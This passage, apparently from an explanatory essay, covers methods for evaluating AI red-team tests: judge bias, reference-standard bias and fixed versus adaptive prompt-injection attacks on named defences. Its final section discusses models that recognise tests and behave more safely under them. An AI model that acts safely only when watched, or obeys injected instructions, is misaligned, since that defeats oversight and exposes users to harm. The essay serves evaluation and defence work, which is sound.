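The first term is the ordinary ASR. The second is the average difference between the label and the judge's verdict in the sample, and adding it removes the judge's bias from the estimate. The sample comes from the test itself, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that error rates from an earlier study still apply. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

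Suppose a judge flags 30 per cent of 10,000 replies, and people label a random sample of 200. In that sample, the judge flagged 60 replies, of which 24 were harmless, and missed 4 successes. The average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts is $(4-24)/200$, or −0.10, which lowers the estimated success rate from 30 to 20 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 5.1 points either side. The 200 labels alone would also give an estimate of 20 per cent, with an interval of about 5.5 points either side, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add little precision.

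She can do better by giving the judge's verdicts less than full weight in both terms. The best weight here, 0.57, narrows the interval to about 4.2 points, which is as precise as using roughly 345 labels without a judge. In general, if verdicts are free and unlimited, the best weight reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. Saving half the labels therefore requires a correlation of about 0.71. The judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, which was right 80 per cent of the time, would save at most 36 per cent of the labels on System A and 38 per cent on System B.

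Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. At best, 500 true labels plus a judge are as useful as 1,000 true labels alone. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller than this maximum. The limit matters most for newly released models, which may be more capable than any available judge.

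The limit matters less for some red-team tests. Comparing a judge's accuracy with a model's makes most sense for questions with right answers, where a judge that can't solve a problem will struggle to grade the solution. A judge with a copy of the rye recipe could recognise a leak by a far more capable assistant, but a weak judge would find it much harder to tell whether a strong model's malware would run.

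Recent papers include these uncertainties in the reported result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that researchers typically publish a single figure with no interval. It estimates the judge's error rates from replies scored by both people and the judge, then builds an interval that covers the uncertainty in this set as well as in the test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluations either treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. Its method includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate and can use different rates for different kinds of output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says researchers should state what an interval covers, since repeated runs of the judge and a new sample of labels are different sources of variation.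 It also cautions that even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

### Labels that come from the test itself

All these corrections treat the labels as independent of the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses a case where they weren't. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items in its code-quality test suite. A language model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with a model's labels. The study's agents and judges also all ran on one model family, so the verdicts and the labels could share mistakes.

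In medicine, a study has incorporation bias when the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard used to judge it. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that this makes the test look better at finding disease and at ruling it out. Their example is a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if surgeons decided to operate on it, but the surgeons had looked at the same scans before deciding. Pavlou and colleagues think the choice was reasonable because no independent standard existed, but the study could only show how well the scans predicted a decision based partly on them.

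Police in the United States relied on a version of this circular reasoning with more steps. A driver suspected of taking drugs may undergo a drug influence evaluation, in which a trained officer questions, searches and examines the driver, then gives an opinion on whether a drug has impaired their driving. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) examines the research that American courts most often hear as evidence that these opinions are accurate.

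The process begins with a roadside sobriety test. If the driver fails, the officer takes this as proof of impairment. A breath test showing little alcohol then rules out drink, and an examination rules out illness and suggests a type of drug. Finally, a laboratory tests the driver's blood or urine for drugs. Finding the type the officer predicted supposedly confirms that the driver was impaired, but it shows only that the driver had taken the drug, which can remain detectable for hours or days after its effects have worn off.

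None of the three studies measured impairment independently. Bigelow, a laboratory experiment, used a record of who had received a drug as its formal reference standard. Compton and Adler, both field studies, used laboratory findings. The only evidence that anyone was impaired came from the sobriety test, and no study reported how often sober people fail it. Kane concludes that the sobriety test served as both the test and the standard for impairment. Compton acknowledged that nobody could determine objectively whether its suspects had been unfit to drive.

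Compton's most prominent result was that when officers claimed a driver had taken drugs, the laboratory found drugs 94 per cent of the time. The study covered 173 drivers whom other officers had already arrested on suspicion. The evaluating officers claimed that all of them had taken drugs, and the laboratory found drugs in 162. Choosing drivers by coin toss would have given about the same percentage, because nearly all of them had drugs in their bodies. The figure also counted an officer as correct if he predicted a stimulant and the laboratory found a sedative. In the Adler study, where the headline figure was 83.5 per cent, officers correctly predicted the laboratory's findings for only 43 per cent of subjects.

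Kane reviewed the studies alone, and a second reader might disagree with some of his judgements. He argues that if the officers were usually wrong about impairment, these studies could not have revealed it, but he doesn't show that they were. A red-team evaluator has the same problem when she reports a judge's precision on replies that are nearly all harmful, because a judge that flagged every reply would also score well.

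### Labelling only the flagged or disputed cases

In both field studies, the laboratory tested almost nobody the officers had judged drug-free, so the researchers could not count the drug users the officers missed. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines who gets checked against the standard. It usually makes a test appear better at finding cases than it is, and worse at clearing people without the condition.

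Red-team evaluators create the same gap when they ask people to check only the replies the judge flagged, as the auditors did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Suppose 1,000 replies include 100 successes, and a judge flags 60 of those and 45 of the failures. Labelling the 105 flagged replies gives a precision of 57 per cent but leaves out the 40 successes the judge missed. If the evaluator calculated the TPR from these labels alone, she would get 100 per cent, because the judge had flagged every success in the labelled set.

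She can correct this by labelling some of the 895 unflagged replies too. If she picks one in five at random, she will label 179 and should find about eight successes. Multiplying by five gives an estimated 40 missed successes and a TPR of 60 per cent. Statisticians have also developed more elaborate corrections. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes 51 methods for studies in which only some patients get the best available test, and notes that medical researchers make limited use of them, perhaps because the methods are complex.

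Checking only the disagreements between two tests causes a subtler problem. Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, describe how it affected chlamydia research. New tests that copy the bacterium's genetic material were probably more sensitive than the older ones. When a new test was positive and the old one negative, researchers didn't know whether the infection was real, so they used a third test to decide, a procedure called discrepant analysis.

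In an invented example of the effect, 100 of 1,000 samples are infected. The old method, growing the bacteria in a culture, finds 80 of the infections and raises no false alarms. The new test finds 90, including 72 of the 80 that the culture found, and raises 45 false alarms. Its true sensitivity, the share of infected samples it catches, is therefore 90 per cent, and its true specificity, the share of uninfected samples it clears, is 95 per cent.

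The new test flags 63 samples that the other test does not, including 18 real infections and the 45 false alarms. The researchers retest these 63 with a third test that works much like the new one. It comes back positive for all 18 infections, but also for 30 of the false alarms, because the same contaminants trigger both tests. The researchers now count 128 samples as infected.

| | True status | Culture as standard | After discrepant analysis |
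|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as infected | 100 | 80 | 128 |
| Of these, new test positive | 90 | 72 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Counted as uninfected | 900 | 920 | 872 |
| Of these, new test negative | 855 | 857 | 857 |
| Specificity | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Culture alone made the new test's specificity look slightly too low. The retest overcorrected, making both sensitivity and specificity look better than they were. It could not have lowered either figure, because each of the 63 retested samples either had its label changed to agree with the new test or kept the label it had. The researchers never retested the 857 samples that were negative on both tests, including two infections that both had missed.

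Most of the distortion arises because the third test resembles the new one. A perfect third test would have confirmed only the 18 real infections, and the new test would then have appeared to have a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The equivalent in red-teaming is to compare a language-model judge with a search for refusal phrases, then use a second language model to settle the cases that only the judge flagged.

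Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against discrepant analysis. Some researchers have modified it by also retesting a sample of the cases on which the tests agreed, but it is still unclear whether this removes the bias. Others have defined infection using several tests on several parts of the body, which can again be circular if the test being evaluated is one of them. Rönn and colleagues reviewed nine studies of how well vaginal swabs detect infection. They rated the definition of infection as a high risk of bias in all but one, because it was either unclear or used results from the vaginal swabs.

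### Substitutes for a perfect standard

Medicine often has no perfect test to serve as the standard, so researchers have developed several substitutes. The simplest is a panel of experts who decide each case without seeing the result of the test under study. Doctors who know that a scan was positive may search the other evidence harder for signs of disease, a problem Pavlou and colleagues call diagnostic review bias. People who label replies after reading the judge's explanation could be biased in the same way. A blind panel can still be wrong, and may make the same mistakes as the test.

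A composite reference standard replaces the panel with a fixed rule for combining several imperfect tests. As Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain, this avoids incorporation bias only if the rule leaves out the test under study. For the bakery, a reply could count as a leak if either a search for the recipe's real quantities or an employee's reading finds one. This rule catches more leaks than either method alone, but it also includes the false alarms of both. Requiring both methods to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more leaks. Because the rule affects the judge's apparent error rates, the evaluator needs to choose it before seeing the verdicts.

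Latent class models do without a standard. They treat the true status of each reply as hidden, and estimate it together with the error rates of all the judges from the pattern of their verdicts. Take three judges whose errors are independent once the true status is fixed. The probability that all three flag a reply is

$$P(1,1,1) = a\,\mathrm{TPR}_1\mathrm{TPR}_2\mathrm{TPR}_3 + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_1\mathrm{FPR}_2\mathrm{FPR}_3$$

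Similar equations hold for the other seven patterns of verdicts. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so only seven of the equations are independent. There are also seven unknowns: $a$ and two error rates for each judge. In principle, the evaluator can solve for all of them without labelling any replies.

The method depends heavily on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose that, of 1,000 replies from the assistant, 30 leak a real recipe, 120 contain an invented rye recipe and 850 contain no recipe. Three judges each flag 90 per cent of recipes, real or invented, and 2 per cent of the other replies, with independent errors within each of those two groups. A latent class model with two groups would fit the data perfectly, giving an estimated leak rate of 15 per cent and, for every judge, a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent. The true leak rate is 3 per cent, and the true FPR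 is nearly 13 per cent. The model separates recipes from other replies because all three judges flag recipes, but their flags don't show which recipes belong to the bakery.

More elaborate latent class models allow the judges' errors to depend on each other. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about this dependence all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of accuracy, so a good fit is little help in choosing between them. Language-model judges often share mistakes, so a latent class model without outside labels is a poor choice for a red-team test.

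*Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables* (Navalkar, Garnacho-Montero and colleagues, September 2026) shows how researchers can measure incorporation bias in their own results. The team studied how early doctors could recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. They were particularly interested in SeptiCyte RAPID, a blood test that measures the activity of two genes. For 419 patients, the reference standard was the opinion of three doctors who had not treated them. These doctors saw temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results and cultures, but not the SeptiCyte result or the level of procalcitonin, another blood marker.

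The statistical model used both hidden results together with five measurements available to the panel, such as temperature and heart rate. The panel had used those five to help decide the diagnosis, which could have inflated the model's performance, so Navalkar and colleagues recalculated it without them. They measured performance as the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model reached 0.85, and the two hidden results alone reached 0.83, so incorporation bias could explain very little of the model's performance at that stage.

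The bias mattered more in a second group, of 353 patients in Andalusia. The doctors who made those diagnoses knew the culture results, and cultures alone scored 0.81 against their decisions. Navalkar and colleagues tell readers to treat the final figure of 0.93, which includes the cultures, as an upper bound. Several of them work for the company that makes SeptiCyte RAPID, so it is to their credit that they published a check that could have reflected badly on the test.

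The check can reveal whether measurements that the panel saw had an advantage, but it can't show that the panel was right. If fever misled the doctors, and the blood test also rose with fever, the hidden test result would still agree with their mistakes. The doctors also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.50 for suspected infections of the lungs and airways, and 0.70 to 0.74 for some other groups.

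### When experts disagree about harm

Errors in the labels can make a perfect judge look inaccurate. Suppose 10 per cent of replies are real successes, and experts label 95 per cent of successes and 95 per cent of failures correctly. Out of 1,000 replies, they will label 140 as successes, 95 correctly and 45 by mistake. A perfect judge would flag only 95 of those 140 and appear to miss almost a third. An evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven methods for doing so. But measuring those error rates requires a source more accurate than the experts.

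For some harms, a researcher can get an outside label to check the judge against. If two specialists disagree about whether a program is working malware, for example, they can run it on an isolated computer. Their disagreement is about a fact, so a slower or more expensive check can settle it.

Other disagreements would remain after any amount of checking. Chouldechova and colleagues point to harms such as stereotyping and hate speech, whose definitions people dispute. Two experts can agree on everything a reply says and still disagree about whether it demeans someone. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with language-model judges, cites research on this problem, called rating indeterminacy, in which more than one rating of the same reply can be reasonable.

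A majority vote produces a single label but hides the disagreement. Suppose three experts read 100 replies. They all call 60 harmless and 20 harmful, but they split on the other 20, with two votes for harm on ten and one vote on the other ten. The harm rate is 20 per cent if all three must agree, 30 per cent by majority, and 40 per cent if one vote is enough. Even if a judge matched the majority label on every reply, that would be no reason to prefer the majority rule to the other two. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting all three rates, or by stating whose view the criterion prioritises and why.

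When experts label replies against a written criterion, each label is evidence of how a qualified person applied that criterion. The labels can show that a judge applies it differently from the experts, which is a fault if the developer has promised to follow the criterion, but they can't establish whether the criterion passes and fails the right replies. If the experts split evenly on a reply, counting the judge's verdict as either correct or incorrect would make the judge's accuracy look more certain than it is.

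## When robustness means surviving a fixed set of attacks

Even a judge that agrees with every expert can score only the attacks that someone sends. Suppose the bakery's developer collects 300 messages that got information out of the old assistant, trains the new one to refuse messages like them, and sends all 300 again. None works, so the developer calls the assistant robust. But the developer used the same 300 messages to build the defence and to test it, and has no other evidence that it works, so "robust" means only "survives these 300 messages". The test could not have shown that a differently worded message would succeed.

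The 300 messages are a fixed attack set, collected in advance and not changed in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. A fixed set can still show that a defence fails on known attacks, or that an old weakness has returned after an update. It is a fair sample of what a customer pasting in tricks from the internet will try, but not of what a competitor's programmer will try after those tricks stop working.

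### What happened to defences for image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, met this problem before language models became common. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten published methods for spotting such pictures. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of them when the attacker didn't know it was there. When the attacker took it into account, the attack succeeded every time and needed only about 10 per cent more alteration than against an unprotected classifier. Attackers could evade all ten methods. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

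*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven of them hid the information that standard attacks use to find damaging changes to a picture, so those attacks failed even though such changes still existed. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

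One of the six had been trained against a weak attack, and its developers reported 80 per cent accuracy under that attack. A stronger attack cut accuracy to 30 per cent. The same training method achieved roughly 50 per cent without the new defence, so adding the defence had made the classifier easier to attack even though its published score went up.

Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims for the other two defences. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the claims for them were weaker. Under attack, one still classified about half its pictures correctly and the other about one in six.

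Athalye and colleagues also list ways to tell a strong defence from a faulty attack. One is to let the attack change a picture without limit. It should then always succeed, since it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If it still fails, the attack is faulty.

By 2020 researchers had largely accepted the criticism. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. Developers had often reused attacks that beat earlier defences without adapting them to their own, so the "adaptive" attacks had themselves become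 a fixed set.

Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed is not an estimate of how many defences in general would fail. *Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2017 paper, found that combining weak defences gave little more protection than using them individually.

### Twelve defences for language models

The same pattern then appeared in research on language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against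 most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent.

The attackers were automated searches and people. More than 500 people entered a contest with 20,000 dollars in prizes. The contest and one of the automated searches had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of these within 800 queries to the target system. The participants together succeeded on all of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 per cent.

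Against one defence, the automated attacker learned to exploit its scorer by repeating a phrase many times, which raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked every successful attack by hand, and human judges ruled on disputed submissions in the contest. These checks make it unlikely that the high success rates come from attacks that only exploited the scorer.

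The table gives some of their results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test of agents that read untrusted text. The fixed attack is one standard injection from AgentDojo. The adaptive search could try up to 800 versions.

| Defence added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
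| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack had a success rate of zero against GPT-5 Mini even with no added defence. A developer could have added a filter that did nothing and truthfully reported that rate. Under the adaptive search, PromptGuard did not change the success rate against that model, whereas Spotlighting lowered it by 28 points.

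Part of the gap between the columns arises because the fixed attack gets one attempt and the search gets hundreds. But the successful searches were usually quick, with a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and the defence. PIGuard's relatively low 71 per cent has another explanation besides robustness. With PIGuard attached, Gemini completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 per cent, and an agent that does less gives an attacker less to exploit.

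Nicholas Carlini took part in all four of these retests, so the results partly reflect the skill of one experienced group of attackers. Each finding still holds, because a single working attack refutes a claim that none exists. But the results may not predict how a less skilled attacker would fare.

### Later retests, and what held

Other attackers have had less success against the same defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) retested several of them, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on smaller models. Averaged over the defences on one model, the highest success rate rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. Against the three named defences, fixed attacks had low success rates and adaptive attacks reached up to 50 per cent, well below the 2025 figures for many of the same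 methods. Adaptive attacks again did better than fixed ones, but how much better depends on the attacker and the model. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks. A guard that nearly eliminated a fixed attack failed in about one case in three once the attacker adapted.

A retest of this kind does not necessarily mean that the original researchers reported anything false. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests jailbreak defences against an attacker who knows them, and describes this as a harder test than the original ones rather than a correction.

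Some defences remained partly effective. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) finished its guard and then let the original attacker revise its attacks against it, with the same budget as before. The attack success rate fell in all six risk categories, from 43.3 to 8.3 per cent in the best case and from 53.3 to 43.3 per cent in the hardest. The attacker had only three rounds of revision, so one with more rounds might have done better.

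*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups facing an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A check in ordinary application code inspected each reply before delivery and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. An attacker can't persuade such a check to make an exception, but if it matched the same strings as the scorer, the scorer would miss any leak that the check missed.

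Progent, another defence that works outside the model, controls which actions an agent may take. Its developers report that their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats the test on a different model, but leaves open whether such designs would withstand a strong, optimised attacker.

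Models have also improved. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of attacks reused from a large public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant developers had solved prompt injection. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a normal task, such as booking a tutor, while an attacker tries to make it take an unrelated and harmless action, such as recording a blood-pressure reading. A program counted an attack as successful only if the agent took exactly that action with almost exactly the right details, so no language model had to judge the result. The attacker was a group of sixteen AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

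Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of seven models. It resisted in 87 of the 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, and in 66 at the full budget. The attacker in that test also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the attacker ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 queries.

Google DeepMind ran this study on its own models with their external defences switched off, so the figures don't describe the product that customers use. The harmless goals also make the test harder to interpret. A model that records an unwanted blood-pressure reading might still refuse to send someone's money away. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because they wanted to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognises danger. They also point out that a series of innocent steps can add up to harm.

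### What zero successes prove

When the bakery's 300 messages all fail, the developer can calculate an upper limit on the success rate, provided the messages are independent draws from some larger population of attacks. If a share $p$ of that population works, the chance that $n$ draws all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

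$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 300$ the limit is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

A limit of 1 per cent is weaker than it sounds, because at that true rate an attacker who sent 300 independent messages of the same kind would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The limit also holds only if the judge misses nothing. If the judge catches only half of real leaks, zero flags in 300 messages puts the limit at 2 per cent.

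Independent attempts are hard to arrange. Suppose the 300 messages are ten basic tricks, each worded 30 ways, and the wording never affects whether a trick works. The developer then has only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is 26 per cent. The 15,000 failed attacks on the output check would give a limit of 0.02 per cent if they were independent. But an adaptive attacker builds each attempt on earlier ones, so they are better understood as a few long searches that found nothing.

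The limit also does not apply to attacks from a different source. Gemini 4 Argon recorded no failures against each of the three weaker attackers in 100 scenarios at 150 queries, so the formula gives an upper limit of 3 per cent. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 per cent of the same scenarios with the same number of queries. The calculation was correct for the weaker attackers, but it provided no information about a stronger one, and testing 10,000 more scenarios with the weaker attackers would not have provided any.

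### Success rate as a curve over effort

Because the result depends so much on the attacker, a single attack success rate leaves out half of the finding. An evaluator can instead record how many attempts each goal took and report the share achieved within every budget:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(B) = \frac{\text{number of goals first achieved within } B \text{ attempts}}{N}$$

$B$ is the budget per goal and $N$ is the number of goals. The curve never falls as $B$ grows. The bakery can read it at 20 messages for a curious customer and at several thousand for a competitor. Kurakin and colleagues' results give a few points on such curves, expressed as success rates.

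| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 queries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Stronger attacker, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Argon is the hardest target in every column, whichever of the two attackers an evaluator uses, but any statement about how safe it is depends on the choice of attacker. The attack success rate against Argon was still rising between 150 queries and the full budget, so a larger budget might well have raised it further.

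When an automated attack's success rate levels off, other attacks may still achieve the remaining goals. The automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but people then succeeded on every scenario where it had failed.

The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 per cent of scenarios when the stronger attacker used a fixed stock of strategies prepared in advance. The figure dropped to 5 per cent when the attacker began with no strategies but carried those it discovered from one scenario to the next, as a real attacker would. The limit on queries per scenario was the same in both cases.

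A curve can also show when a defence slows attackers down without stopping them. In one contest challenge, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini model, compared with 0.4 per cent against the same model with MELON. A figure that counts the challenge as beaten if anyone succeeds would hide this difference. The contest is only rough evidence that MELON slows attackers, because participants differed in skill and, on another model, submissions succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it.

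### Whether "adaptive" has an end

A developer could fairly complain that this standard can never be met, because a critic can always say that a stronger attacker would have succeeded. "Robust to adaptive attack" is not much clearer than "robust", because the attacker's strength is undefined, just as "harmful" was when nobody had stated a criterion. The history supports the complaint. The image defences of 2020 had mostly passed tests that their developers called adaptive, and in 2025 and 2026 two sets of adaptive attacks gave very different success rates for MetaSecAlign and MELON.

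Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust. The strongest evidence an experiment can give is that researchers tried hard to break the defence and failed. This follows from an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe, in which an attacker needs only one attack that works while a defender has to show that none does.

Despite this complaint, an adaptive attacker's failure is some evidence of robustness, because the attacker might have found a remaining weakness, while rerunning the 300 old messages could not have revealed one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the attacker finds weaknesses that exist, which an evaluator can measure separately.

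One way to make a robustness claim definite is to decide in advance when the attacker must stop. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack for image classifiers, a set of four attacks with the same settings for every defence. Anyone can run it and get a comparable figure, but because the attacks never change, a developer could build a defence designed to withstand those particular attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defended models. RobustBench addresses this problem by listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy found in any evaluation. A gap between the two figures shows that a tailored attack exposed errors that AutoAttack missed.

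*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests language-model agents by combining a fixed set of attacks with adaptation. The attacker starts with an injection from the set, which provides the starting point of the curve, and revises it if it fails. The researchers define success for each injection before the first attempt.

The limit should come from the threat model, not the evaluator's convenience. Athalye and colleagues object to stopping an attack after a few thousand steps, since a defence that makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one is not more robust. Their objection is weaker when the limit also exists outside the test. If the bakery blocks customers after 20 messages, a budget of 20 is realistic for anyone who can't open new accounts.

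Another remedy is to withhold an attacker from the developer until the defence is finished. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers set aside when training a model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt to the new version, and the earlier result no longer counts. The held-out attacker should also differ from those used in development. A developer who had tuned Argon against two of the three weaker Gemini attackers and held out the third would have seen perfect resistance and missed the 13 scenarios that the stronger attacker could win.

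### Formal certificates

A formal certificate removes the attack set altogether. For an image classifier $f$ and a picture $x$, it is a proof that

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every change } \delta \text{ that alters no pixel by more than } \varepsilon$$

The proof covers every change within the limit $\varepsilon$, including those no attacker has thought of, so the developer does not need to guess how strong attackers will become. Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences with proofs of this general kind from their retest.

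The certificate still covers only the property the developer chose to prove. A classifier that labels every picture a cat satisfies the equation, because no change to a picture changes the label. Even for a useful classifier, the proof does not cover an attacker who turns the picture upside down if that changes any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$.

Language models lack both ingredients. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can send a language model any text, so no natural limit corresponds to $\varepsilon$, and that harm has no formal definition on which to base a proof. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow problems they can state exactly. They also present the opposing view, that small changes to pictures were always a toy problem and that researchers have rightly moved on to real attackers. Researchers can pursue both scientific understanding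 and security against real attackers if each paper states which is its aim, because a proof about a toy problem is not evidence that a product is safe.

Some agent systems do come with guarantees by design. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because these choose their actions before reading any untrusted text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only a limited range of tasks, since an agent that must read an email to find out what to do cannot plan everything beforehand. A guarantee also holds only under its assumptions. The paper that introduced MELON called it a "provable defense", but an attacker who knew its design succeeded in 95 per cent of scenarios on one model.

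The bakery could prove that no message will get the rye recipe's real weights, written as digits, past a filter. That proof would hold against every attacker, but only under the filter's definition of a leak, which leaves out proportions. Customers don't need the recipe, so a better solution is to delete it from the assistant's instructions. The bakery can't delete information that the assistant needs, such as a customer's delivery address.

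## When the tested model responds to the test or helps to run it

In the tests described so far, attackers adapt and judges make mistakes, but everyone assumes that the target system behaves the same way with an evaluator as with a customer. Suppose the bakery's assistant keeps the rye recipe secret whenever a message looks like part of a test, but gives it to anyone who writes like an ordinary customer. The judge would correctly score every test as a pass, and customers would still get the recipe. Passes, however many, are evidence only of how the system behaves under test. To draw a conclusion about ordinary use, the evaluator also needs evidence that the system behaves the same way outside the test.

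### How often models recognise a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use, without implying that the model is conscious. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in writing and acting on it. Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour.

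A short calculation shows how recognition and behaviour combine. Let $q$ be the share of test conversations that the model treats as tests, and $r$ the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Let $h_t$ be its rate of harmful replies when it treats a conversation as a test, and $h_u$ the rate when it treats one as real. If the conversations are otherwise alike, the harm rates in testing and in use are

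$$H_{\text{test}} = q\,h_t + (1-q)\,h_u \qquad H_{\text{use}} = r\,h_t + (1-r)\,h_u$$

and the test is wrong by

$$H_{\text{use}} - H_{\text{test}} = (q-r)(h_u-h_t)$$

The error is zero if the model cannot tell tests from use, or if it can but behaves the same way in both.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each one came from. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

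If the ratings of tests and of real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, a model with a score of 0.89 could identify about 81 per cent of tests while mistaking 19 per cent of real conversations for tests. Suppose this model gave harmful replies 1 per cent of the time when it classified a conversation as a test and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The evaluator would measure a harmful reply rate of 1.8 per cent, while the rate for users would be 4.2 per cent.

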